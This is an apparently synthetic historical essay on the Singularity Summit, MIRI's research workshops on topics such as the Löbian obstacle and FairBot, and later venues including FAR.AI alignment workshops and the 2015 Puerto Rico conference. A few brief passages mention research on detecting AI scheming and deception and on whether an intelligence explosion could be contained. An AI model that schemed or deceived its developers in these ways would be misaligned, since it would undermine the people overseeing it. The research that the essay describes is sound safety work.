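# The Legacy of the Singularity Summit and the Venues That Replaced It for AI Risk

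## The Singularity Summit, its sale in 2012 and the buyer's later events

The Singularity Summit was an annual conference on the future of technology, held in the San Francisco Bay Area and New York from 2006 to 2012. In those years it was the main recurring public event where speakers discussed AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. The Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit, organised the conference and sold it in December 2012 to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that offers education and events on new technology. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

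After the sale, people concerned about AI risk kept meeting at MIRI's research workshops, a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and effective altruism conferences. A common account is that the discussion moved from public spectacle to academic and professional forums. The accuracy of this account depends partly on how much of the Summit concerned AI risk and what the new owner did with the event.

### The Summit and the word in its name

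MIRI founded the Summit with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. The first was held at Stanford University, and the conference stayed in the Bay Area until 2008. It then alternated between New York, which hosted in 2009 and 2011, and the Bay Area. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a web page with the talks from all seven years, says a typical Summit had about 25 speakers over two days and an audience of over 800. MIRI gave a higher attendance figure, about 1,000, in a notice that IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, circulated before a visit from MIRI's staff in December 2012.

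"Singularity" has several senses, all of which had a place at the Summit. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, suggested the term on a panel in 1982. He meant the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which events would be unintelligible to present-day humans. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* (2012), a talk at the last Summit, he still held that even a friend who travelled to that future and reported back could not make it understandable. Kurzweil uses the term more broadly for a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, a definition reproduced in *The Promise of Technology*, a set of Oregon State University course slides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI with partners in 2000, used it more narrowly for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own abilities, each gain speeding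 the next, until it far surpasses humans. He devoted his talk at the 2007 Summit to sorting the word's meanings into "three major schools of thought".

A conference's programme depends a good deal on which sense of "Singularity" its organisers choose. A talk on gene sequencing fits easily into a conference on Kurzweil's Singularity but has no obvious place at one on Yudkowsky's.

Four features are enough to describe a venue like this one and compare it with others: who may attend, whether the press is present, what the talks are about, and what the event produces.

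The Kurzweil Library's announcement of the last Summit, *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012), described it as "open to the public". Journalists also attended. At the 2012 event, a *Wall Street Journal* journalist interviewed Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, in a video that a futurist website reposted as *Artificial Intelligence* (2012). A critic from The New Atlantis (2009) reported live from that year's Summit in New York, after skipping the morning's first talks because they seemed "pretty peripheral to the Singularity".

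The Summit mainly produced attention, along with whatever recruits and donors that attention brought. MIRI's page offers audio recordings and transcripts, some of them made by volunteers, but no volume of papers. The event did sometimes lead to scholarship. An invitation to speak in 2009 prompted the philosopher David Chalmers to think further about the intelligence explosion, and he wrote a paper as a result.

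"Spectacle" is a fair word for some of this, though the organisers would not have chosen it. The 2012 announcement said the Summit began as "the first academic symposium for dialogue on the Technological Singularity". Academic computer scientists do not seem to have seen it that way. Forbes (2009) quoted a candidate in Berkeley's computer science programme, who had not attended, as saying that no colleague there or elsewhere had ever mentioned the Singularity. That is one person's impression, but it fits what MIRI heard three years later, when it was looking for a new name.

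### Counting the 2012 programme

Of the four features, the subject of the talks is the hardest to judge from reputation and the easiest to check. MIRI's list for 2012 has seventeen entries, which leaves sixteen sessions after excluding the opening remarks. In the count below, a session belongs under AI risk only if its main subject is large-scale harm from advanced AI. Any other session mainly about AI, its prospects or its consequences goes under AI in general.

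| Main subject | Sessions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | Muehlhauser | 1 |
| AI in general | Kurzweil, Mitchell, Hanson, Armstrong, Vinge, Norvig | 6 |
| Everything else | Grandin, the Thiel Fellows, Galef, Avey, Pinker, Kahneman, Zimmer, Tallinn, Wilbanks | 9 |

Muehlhauser's "The Singularity, Promise and Peril" is the only clear case. The last row includes Steven Pinker on the history of violence, Linda Avey on personal genomics and Carl Zimmer on viruses. Several placements are debatable.

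Stuart Armstrong's talk *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) was mostly about forecasting. Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had gone through 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. He concluded that experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and that about a third of predictions put its arrival 15 to 25 years away. MIRI later added a note to its summary of the underlying paper, warning that the findings rest on a dataset error. Towards the end of the talk, Armstrong argued that many designs for general AI could behave in unexpected and dangerous ways, so programmers should have to show moderate sceptics that a design is safe. Those who cannot, he said, should have to answer the question "why are you going ahead?" The argument about AI risk was serious but took only a few minutes, so the talk stays under AI in general.

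Vinge's talk was similar. It was a cheerful survey of four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: ordinary AI research, computers that extend a human mind, a world full of networked microprocessors, and crowds of people working through the internet. Vinge remarked that first movers in biology had done "terrible things to their potential competitors", and called the networked microprocessors the most frightening of the four. But he thought that people plus the internet would probably get there first and could then guide the rest safely.

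The economist Robin Hanson described a society of emulated minds, which are software copies of human brains. Meetup's listing for a longer London version, *Singularity Saturday, with Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson*, calls it an economic analysis, so it goes under AI in general, if only because an emulation is a mind running on a computer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, later became a prominent funder of work on AI risk, but his 2012 talk was about metaphysics, so he is not a second speaker for the top row. Hanson summarised it in *Em Econ, London Style* as the odd coincidence of being born just decades before a Singularity. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Singularity Summit talks* described it as an argument for deism based on the idea that our world is a simulation. Peter Norvig's "Channeling the Flood of Data" is classed under AI because of its title and Norvig's standing as an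 AI researcher, which is thin evidence.

None of this changes the result much. Moving both Armstrong and Vinge into the top row gives three sessions out of sixteen, and the stricter reading gives only one, even though the conference's owner existed to work on AI risk.

The programme had once been more focused. In 2006, setting aside panels, introductions and a follow-up session, there were eleven talks, and seven had titles that named the Singularity, superintelligence, the intelligence explosion or existential risk (risk to the survival of humanity). Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who coined the term "existential risk", spoke on "Artificial Intelligence and existential risks". By 2011 the programme included talks on regenerative medicine, the history of Bayes' theorem and a Russian project for immortality by 2045, as well as Yudkowsky's talk on open problems in "Friendly AI", MIRI's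 name for advanced AI whose goals remain good for humans. In 2012 only one of the sixteen talks, Muehlhauser's, had a title that named any of the four 2006 topics. Titles are a crude measure, but the drop is too large to be an accident of wording.

### Why MIRI sold it

Singularity University (2012) announced the sale on 6 December, less than two months after that last programme. It bought the conference, the Singularity Institute brand and the domain singularity.org. MIRI agreed to change its name and was to "remain as co-producers of the Singularity Summit in some succeeding years". Neither side's announcement gave a price. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), most of the money would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" and would not be used for daily running costs.

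Muehlhauser gave the reasons in the same newsletter. MIRI had spent twelve years mostly building a movement of supporters and potential researchers through the Summit, the website LessWrong and other programmes. He wrote that it had now done this "Well Enough to Pivot to Research". MIRI had also just spun off its rationality training into a separate organisation, and in November it had tested a week-long mathematics workshop with four participants. In Singularity University's press release, he added that MIRI wanted to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

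The newsletter was also a fundraising letter, with a matching drive of up to $115,000, which gave the organization an incentive to tell donors "mission accomplished". The claim was also conditional, since qualified researchers were available "if we can afford to hire them". Muehlhauser's later comments leave it unclear how much the Summit had contributed to the pool of researchers. In February 2013, he wrote that too few of the people MIRI was finding could think sensibly about the future until Yudkowsky set out to build a community around good reasoning. He was crediting LessWrong, and he did not mention the Summit.

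Joshua Fox (2013), a supporter, made a blunter case for selling in *The Singularity Wars*, an essay on LessWrong. He argued that the Summit "was always off-topic" for MIRI, and described it as the institute's main publicity device. Well-known scientists and inventors gave MIRI some credibility by appearing, and in return talked about whatever interested them. MIRI's own people sometimes spoke about the intelligence explosion, but often strayed onto rationality or scientific method. Fox thought the result looked much more like Singularity University than like MIRI, so the sale put the conference where it belonged. A commenter named Larks, who had donated to MIRI before, was "delighted" and now expected to give more. Larks had found it bizarre to give stage time to people who did not really agree with the institute.

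The 2012 count supports Fox, but the 2006 programme is evidence against the word "always". Fox also said in the comments that some of MIRI's people had influenced this view of Singularity University, so it was not entirely independent.

Fox also claimed that Singularity University had little to do with the Singularity even in Kurzweil's sense, because it dealt with "whizzy next-gen technology" while Kurzweil wrote about a transformation of the human condition around the 2040s. Muehlhauser replied in the comments that Singularity University would surely disagree. Kurzweil's Singularity, he argued, is the whole process of accelerating change up to the point where the world is transformed, and the university helps people contribute to that process or at least ride it. He also expected the university to dispute Fox's statement that Kurzweil had served on MIRI's board for several years. Muehlhauser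 thought Kurzweil had attended one meeting at most and, judging by the minutes, had not known he was on the board for most of that time.

Fox conceded part of this, agreeing that Kurzweil writes a great deal about a moment when change becomes blindingly fast and that Singularity University works on today's slower stage. But Fox thought the word could now mean accelerating change in general and saw no point in fighting over it. Muehlhauser had made a similar point in the press release, saying that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. Muehlhauser's stated reason for changing MIRI's name was to prevent future confusion between the two organisations.

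MIRI had another reason to be glad to lose the word "Singularity". In early 2013 it explained that it had done market research on its new name, and that researchers in particular said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". That sort of name had drawn a crowd to the conference, but it put off the people MIRI now wanted. To hire from mathematics departments, MIRI needed to sound like one of the places where mathematicians already worked.

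### The buyer's summits

Kurzweil had co-founded Singularity University with Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the X Prize competitions. Its corporate partners in 2012 included Google, Nokia and GE. The company planned to expand the Summit and build it on the subjects it already taught: AI and robotics; energy and environment; biotechnology; medicine and neuroscience; networks and computing; nanotechnology; entrepreneurship; and design. These subjects did not include AI risk. Rob Nail, the chief executive, said the company was proud to support serious research on the implications of AI, and described that research as MIRI's work.

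The first large event after the sale took place on 15 and 16 November 2013 at the Franz Liszt Academy of Music in Budapest, in a hall for about 800. Singularity University (2013) billed it as the first major programme of its kind "aimed at educating executives on understanding and using exponential technologies", meaning technologies whose performance keeps doubling. Kurzweil and Diamandis both spoke, and Diamandis promised attendees the "tools and thinking necessary to expand business and create new markets". The buyer called the event Summit Europe instead of using the name it had just bought. Still, Brad Templeton described it in *Robocars European Tour* (2013) as a combination of the Singularity Summit series and the company's own programme. Templeton was advertising the event and offered a discount code, but he knew both programmes, having spoken at the 2009 Summit and since become a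 teacher at Singularity University.

A year later the European summit moved to Amsterdam. The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity University Summit Europe 2014* (2014) announced an audience of more than 900 senior executives, entrepreneurs and policy makers, and listed the session topics in some detail. Artificial intelligence, machine learning and deep learning appear at the end of a list on robotics, after telepresence and drones. A session on organising society covers unemployment and inequality, and, under ethics, "Privacy, Security, Discrimination". The published topics therefore included harms from technology that a company or regulator might have to deal with that year, but not catastrophe. A speaker may still have raised it, since three of those billed for Amsterdam, Diamandis, Templeton and the AI specialist Neil Jacobstein, had spoken at the Singularity Summit when MIRI ran it.

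MIRI does not seem to have co-produced any of these later events. Its page on the Summit still describes the conference, in the present tense, as a joint production with Singularity University, but lists nothing after 2012. The Budapest and Amsterdam announcements do not mention MIRI. The clause about "some succeeding years" did not commit anyone to a particular year, and both parties seem to have let it lapse.

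Singularity University held a Global Summit in San Francisco in 2016, and the format spread as local partners held national summits in countries including South Africa, Spain and India. The South African summit is the best documented of those still running. TechSmart reported that the 2025 edition, sponsored by the financial group Old Mutual, drew more than 2,000 people from over 600 companies. ITWeb's *AI, quantum to dominate Singularity SA 2026* (2026) gave the dates of the eighth edition as 21 and 22 October 2026, at a convention centre in Johannesburg. Promotional text in BusinessTech (2026) brings back the old name, calling the event the "2026 Singularity Summit".

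The advance programme for Johannesburg gave AI far more prominence than Amsterdam had, with a strong focus on AI factories, agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and emotional intelligence in machines. It also included quantum computing and crypto economies. Singularity South Africa's *Summit Adds Experts on Quantum Computing, Sovereign AI* (2026) announced a speaker on regenerative skin treatments and another on social media and young people's mental health. These announcements, too, left out AI risk, although a subject that an executive audience might never have heard of in 2014 was in the news every week by 2026. Diamandis runs a separate annual gathering near Los Angeles, the Abundance Summit, which Singularity's *The Abundance Summit made one thing clear* describes as a meeting of founders, chief executives, scientists and investors.

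Singularity University acquired the Summit's name by contract and kept nearly the same format, with well-known speakers in a large hall over two days. The audience changed more than the format. MIRI had marketed the Summit to the public as a chance to hear about the future, while Singularity University marketed its events to managers as a chance to prepare for it. The subjects were very different from those of the 2006 Summit, but they continued most of the 2012 program, in which nine of the sixteen sessions were about neither AI nor its dangers. Singularity University had no reason to keep a place for AI risk alongside genomics and robotics, and MIRI had given up that place voluntarily.

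## MIRI's research workshops and what they produced

A MIRI research workshop was nearly the opposite of a Summit. Typically about ten people, most of them young mathematicians and computer scientists, met for anything from a weekend to three weeks to work on unsolved problems. MIRI chose the participants. There was no audience, and MIRI's published participant lists include no journalists. The 2013 workshops opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems. A successful workshop produced a paper.

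### The trial week and the 2013 series

MIRI tried the workshop format from 11 to 18 November 2012, a few weeks after the last Summit. It listed the four participants as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz, both of Google. Christiano brought an idea about how a system of logic could reason about its own probabilities. The group spent the week proving that one version after another would fail. A day after the workshop was due to end, they had a version that looked as if it might work.

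Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the success of that week suggested the strategy for the following year. The new workshops aimed to find researchers MIRI should hire, expose others to its research problems, and make progress on those problems.

| Month in 2013 | Place | Length | Participants | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Berkeley | 3 weeks | 12 | As many open problems as possible |
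| July | Berkeley | 1 week | 8 | Logical omniscience, self-reflective agents |
| September | Berkeley | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory |
| November | Oxford | 1 week | 11 | Logical omniscience, self-reflective agents |
| December | Berkeley | 1 week | 13 | Logical omniscience, self-reflective agents |

The April workshop was partly a way for MIRI to learn quickly which problems it could make progress on and which people were likely to contribute, though only five of the twelve participants could stay for all three weeks.

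The July group was smaller and got less done per day. Its main result was a negative one about reasoners that lack "logical omniscience", the ability to know every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Standard probability theory unrealistically assumes that reasoners have this ability. Without it, a method that learns to be certain of true statements of the form "every number has this property" can end up giving zero probability to true statements of the slightly more complex form "for every number there is another that stands in this relation to it". The work from Oxford continued in December, after which MIRI released seven short technical reports.

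### The Löbian obstacle

Much of this work concerned a problem that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in a June 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which approve building successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals.

An AI that can rewrite its own code risks damaging its goals with each rewrite, and the risks compound. If each rewrite carries a 1% risk of a ruinous mistake, the chance of getting through a hundred without one is about 37%. Yudkowsky argued in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post introducing the paper, that this makes statistical testing unsuitable for the most dangerous changes. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, however many steps follow, so the paper starts from an idealised agent that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal.

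This agent might consider building a successor that uses the same formal system, S, a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving statements. The agent cannot foresee every action the successor will consider and knows only that the successor will act when S proves the action safe. To approve the successor, the agent needs the general principle that whatever S proves is true. But the agent's own proofs are also in S, so S would have to prove its own reliability.

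Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955, rules this out. For any statement φ, if S can prove "if φ is provable in S, then φ is true", then S can already prove φ. A system that proved this implication for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

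The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor can then approve only a still weaker one, so each generation can prove less than the one before. The mathematician Nik Weaver, who gave a tutorial on the first day of the December workshop, pointed out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that a machine editing its own code has the same problem, since it cannot affirm even that the reasoning it used before the edit was sound. As one possible solution, he considered letting the successor prove theorems but not act.

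Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle for purely logical agents. They left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities, as any realistic AI would have to.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why this model should be more relevant to future AI than other self-improving systems, such as the Chinese economy or a chess program that tunes its own settings, and suggested that there might be ten billion equally plausible models. Yudkowsky answered that a precise formalisation is useful even when it is wrong, because people can then state exactly what it fails to do. He compared the problem to chess, where knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is a long way from building a chess computer, but anyone who cannot explain how to play perfectly even with unlimited computing power is confused about the game. This is a good argument for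 studying some idealised problem, but a weaker one for studying this problem in particular.

Work on the problem has continued since the workshops ended. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies the same obstacle in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, and proposes two that avoid it. Abram Demski, who attended the July 2013 workshop, was still working on the problem in 2025, when he wrote *Understanding Trust* with Hsia and Rapoport. The paper notes Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents do tile, but the paper sketches basic results of that kind.

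### Two papers

"Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", the paper from the trial week, deals with a related limit. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define which of its own sentences are true. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the paper's result as a "loophole": such a language can still contain its own probability function and make statements about those probabilities that are accurate to within any margin, however small.

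The sentence "You assign this sentence a probability below 30%" becomes false if believed and true if disbelieved. A reasoner can avoid the contradiction by assigning it 30% while remaining unsure whether its own figure is slightly above or below that. The proof shows that such a consistent assignment exists but gives no method for computing it. Online readers of the draft found a mistake in the statement of the main theorem, but the proof still held. John Baez, a mathematician at the University of California, Riverside, wrote about the draft on his blog and attended the December workshop.

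"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) puts Löb's theorem to constructive use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The paper studies players that are computer programs able to read each other's source code. Earlier researchers had found a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. That is safe but brittle, because two versions with trivial differences in their code will defect against each other.

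FairBot is more flexible. It cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots will cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates", and let □ mean "it is provable that". By the programs' definition, □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would include a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is then provable, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

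Vladimir Slepnev had already proved this in an unpublished draft. The paper added a general theory of such programs and an improved program, PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against programs that always cooperate, and never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The paper also identified several obstacles to finding a best possible program. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, extended the approach to programs with limited computing resources.

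### How well the workshops worked

The five workshops of 2013 drew 35 different researchers, plus seven visitors who came only for the first day. The participant counts add up to 55, so many people attended more than once. Fifteen of the 35 had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, and three held faculty posts. MIRI received 227 serious applications between June and December. By the end of the year, it had judged 60 of them promising and had 47 left to process. Twenty-three of the promising applicants attended a workshop that year, and about half of those 23 had little or no earlier contact with MIRI.

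The workshops were most successful at recruiting. MIRI expected to hire two participants in early 2014, and Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares joined that year. Soares had worked through several textbooks from MIRI's recommended list to qualify for a workshop, and he was running MIRI by 2016. The workshops led to less independent work by other participants than Muehlhauser had hoped. The participants were "almost exclusively younger than 30" and had published little. The leading researchers MIRI wanted to work with complained most often that its writing was not formal enough, or too unclear to be worth the effort.

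Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI had produced about as much public research on Friendly AI in 2013 as from 2000 to 2012. The earlier output was small, consisting by his account of a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers. He also thought that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those earlier years, most of it unpublished, than all the 2013 workshops combined.

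People outside MIRI had more basic doubts. In October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed strategy with three of them, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) gives the transcript. Muehlhauser said that technical work attracted stronger thinkers than strategy research and got more traction with academics. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher, questioned whether mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, doubted that having some learned, hard-to-inspect parts would necessarily make an AI dangerous. Muehlhauser granted that the quickest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which the workshops were not studying.

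The most thorough outside assessment came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, reviewed five results that MIRI had chosen from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part, and they found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. All the leading AI systems are now based on deep learning, so this looks like the review's most damaging finding.

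The review did not cover the 2013 papers, and MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion. The verdict was lukewarm, with one clear exception, a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that a reviewer found technically impressive. Both had attended the Oxford workshop in November 2013, according to MIRI's list of the events, *Research Workshops*. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, partly to recognise its early work in describing the problem of aligning AI with human values. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year. It also worried that MIRI's way of communicating had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive. A year later it committed $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

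### From logic to machine learning, 2014 to 2018

After a nine-day meeting of veterans in May 2014, MIRI reorganised the workshops around newcomers. Between May and August 2015 it held six three-day introductory workshops on decision theory, uncertainty about logical statements, and "Vingean reflection", which is named after Vinge and concerns how an agent can reason about successors too intelligent for it to predict. Each workshop had four MIRI staff and five to seven outside participants.

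Scott Garrabrant, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, came to the first of these workshops and joined MIRI the same year. He devised logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. MIRI considered it more impressive than its older work. Garrabrant had the idea while walking to work, so the workshops contributed to it only by bringing him to MIRI.

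MIRI's workshops drew a wider range of participants in 2016. Between 28 May and 17 June, the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI included four workshops in Berkeley, each lasting one or two days and attended by 14 to 20 people. Participants came from institutions such as Google Research, IBM Research, Stanford and Oxford. The workshops covered transparency, robustness, specifying human preferences, and agents in environments with other agents. An engineer working on ordinary AI systems would have recognised most of these as real problems, but would have been much less likely to see the Löbian obstacle that way.

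MIRI announced a second research agenda in May 2016, aimed at AI systems derived from present-day machine learning. It then held workshops on machine learning and safety in August, October and December, attended by 11, 8 and 10 people. Participants worked on questions such as how to discourage an AI from causing side effects. MIRI also continued its logic workshops, and 13 people, mostly veterans, met for the ninth that November.

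In November 2017 a weekend workshop compared MIRI's research with that of Christiano, who had moved to the AI company OpenAI. The last event on MIRI's list took place on 20–22 July 2018. Its 13 participants were mainly research interns from MIRI and from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley.

### MIRI returns to the public

MIRI changed direction again in 2023. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, but that policymakers and the public had become much more willing to discuss the danger since the release of ChatGPT. MIRI would now seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI and explain its views to a broad audience. It would continue some research, but its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024)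 called public communication and policy change "our new top priority".

Most readers who replied on the Effective Altruism Forum approved. But one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from doing technical research. Another asked why MIRI, which needed to persuade decision-makers, published its main views on LessWrong and not in peer-reviewed journals, despite having held them for decades.

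The largest product of the new strategy was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025). By then MIRI had separate communications and governance teams. Its fundraiser that winter brought in about $3.4 million, including matched donations. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) calls this the strongest result in its history, although it was only 56% of the goal. MIRI was now asking donors to pay for its return to outreach, after asking them in 2012 to pay for its exit. In autumn 2026 it was publishing policy memos, including one on Chinese statements about AI governance, and giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the book.

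*MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* describes technical research as MIRI's main focus from 2000 to about 2022, but Muehlhauser wrote in his review of 2013 that most of its efforts from 2006 until early 2013 went into outreach. His account fits the Summit years better, and it makes the workshops part of roughly a decade of research between two periods of public outreach. MIRI's recent outreach differs from the earlier work in being about AI risk, which had little place at the last Summit.

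### Who holds alignment workshops now

Other organisations have taken over the technical meetings. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, runs a series called the Alignment Workshop on a scale MIRI never attempted. More than 150 researchers attended the Singapore workshop in 2025 (*FAR.AI Staff*), and more than 300 attended the one in San Diego that December, just before the machine learning conference NeurIPS (*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, 2025). The London workshop in March 2026 drew over 200, and *Past Events* lists another in Seoul that July. People who want to attend fill in a form expressing interest (*Events*).

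These events are workshops mainly in name. The London programme, published in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), had 34 talks over two days, and FAR.AI put recordings on YouTube. That format is closer to the Summit's than to a dozen people trying to prove a theorem. The subject matter differed from the Summit's, since every talk in London was about AI and nearly all dealt with its risks or how to oversee it. The speakers included officials from the European Union's AI Office and researchers from universities and Google DeepMind.

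Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said in London that many theoretical proposals for alignment remain disconnected from how developers train and use real systems. MIRI had heard much the same complaint a decade earlier. Shah's colleague Victoria Krakovna gave one of the shorter talks, on setting traps to detect scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. She had attended MIRI's decision theory workshop in June 2015, when she was at Harvard.

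FAR.AI also holds smaller meetings on single problems. On 13 February 2026 it brought together roughly 25 researchers in San Francisco to work on detecting and preventing deception by AI systems. That was about twice as many as MIRI had in Berkeley in April 2013.

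## The 2015 Puerto Rico conference and the entry of AI risk into academic forums

A closed expert conference is larger than a MIRI workshop and much less public than the Summit. Its organisers invite several dozen people from different professions, exclude the press, and hope to produce a document that most of the guests will sign. The most important one for AI risk was "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The host was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology and had started at MIT the previous May. This was FLI's first conference, and it told the public about the event only after it was over.

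### Rules and programme

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee. They included Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who was FLI's president, and all three founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Peter Norvig of Google and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who together wrote the standard AI textbook, were also on the committee, but nobody from MIRI was. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, funded the conference, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre he had co-founded, helped to organise it.

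FLI excluded journalists so that people would speak candidly. It also invoked a stricter version of "Chatham House Rules". The ordinary rule lets people repeat what they heard if they don't identify the speaker, but in Puerto Rico nobody could share a talk or a remark without the speaker's permission. Most speakers seem to have given it, since FLI has posted slides for 13 of the 17 talks. Outsiders can therefore read much of the prepared material, but not the panel discussions.

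The first morning had one overview talk on each of four themes: law, economics, the prospects of human-level AI, and the long-term future of AI. Each theme then got a three-hour session of short talks followed by a panel. Early afternoons were for "free play" and small groups on the beach. The organisers deferred all questions about machines' goals and ethics from the session on human-level AI to that afternoon's session on the long-term future, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

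The four speakers in that session were Nick Bostrom, Tallinn, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX. The panel included Shane Legg of DeepMind, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The organisers wanted them to discuss what would probably follow an intelligence explosion, whether people could contain such an AI, and whether MIRI's "friendly AI" was possible.

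AI risk had one of the four main sessions in Puerto Rico, compared with one in sixteen at the last Summit. The other three covered jobs, timelines and legal liability, which guests could discuss even if they rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion. The organisers illustrated the liability problem with self-driving cars, whose makers would face 16,000 lawsuits and get no thanks if the cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States.

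### Comparing the guest lists

The participants' booklet, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), contains 77 biographies. According to the speaker lists that MIRI published for the seven Summits, 17 of these people (22%) had spoken at one or more: Armstrong, Bostrom, Dileep George, Robin Hanson, Demis Hassabis, Neil Jacobstein, Christof Koch, Legg, Muehlhauser, Anders Sandberg, Tallinn, Tegmark, Michael Vassar, Vinge, Wendell Wallach, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Yudkowsky. At least seven people in the group photograph, including the writer Sam Harris, have no entry in the booklet, but none of the seven had spoken at a Summit.

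The overlap was far from even across the programme.

| Session | Named speakers and panellists | Earlier Summit speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Overview talks | 4 | 0 |
| Economic impact of AI | 7 | 1 (Hanson) |
| Creating human-level AI | 7 | 2 (Hassabis, George) |
| Intelligence explosion | 8 | 5 (Bostrom, Tallinn, Legg, Vinge, Yudkowsky) |
| Law and ethics | 6 | 0 |

Summit speakers filled five of the eight places in the session on the intelligence explosion and three of the 24 places elsewhere. So the case for taking an intelligence explosion seriously still came largely from people who had spoken at the Summit, but FLI had given most of the program to people who had not.

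Some of the 77 attendees were newcomers. They included Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society; Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI); and David Vladeck, a law professor who had run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. Google sent its general counsel, Kent Walker, and a senior manager for public policy. Eleven attendees worked for Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, compared with five for MIRI.

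Economists were less of a change from the Summit, where Hanson and Tyler Cowen had both spoken. But Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT and Ajay Agrawal of Toronto studied how technology affects firms and workers, a topic on which governments already wanted advice. AI researchers were not new either, since Norvig, Rodney Brooks and Sebastian Thrun had all accepted invitations from MIRI. However, the Summit had lacked people who held office in the profession, whose signatures would look almost like an official view.

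### The letter, the gift and the grants

FLI got those signatures within days. The letter was already circulating at the conference, according to a participant's note on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's centre at Oxford. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that more than 70 people had signed by 11 January. They included the DeepMind founders, Dietterich, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

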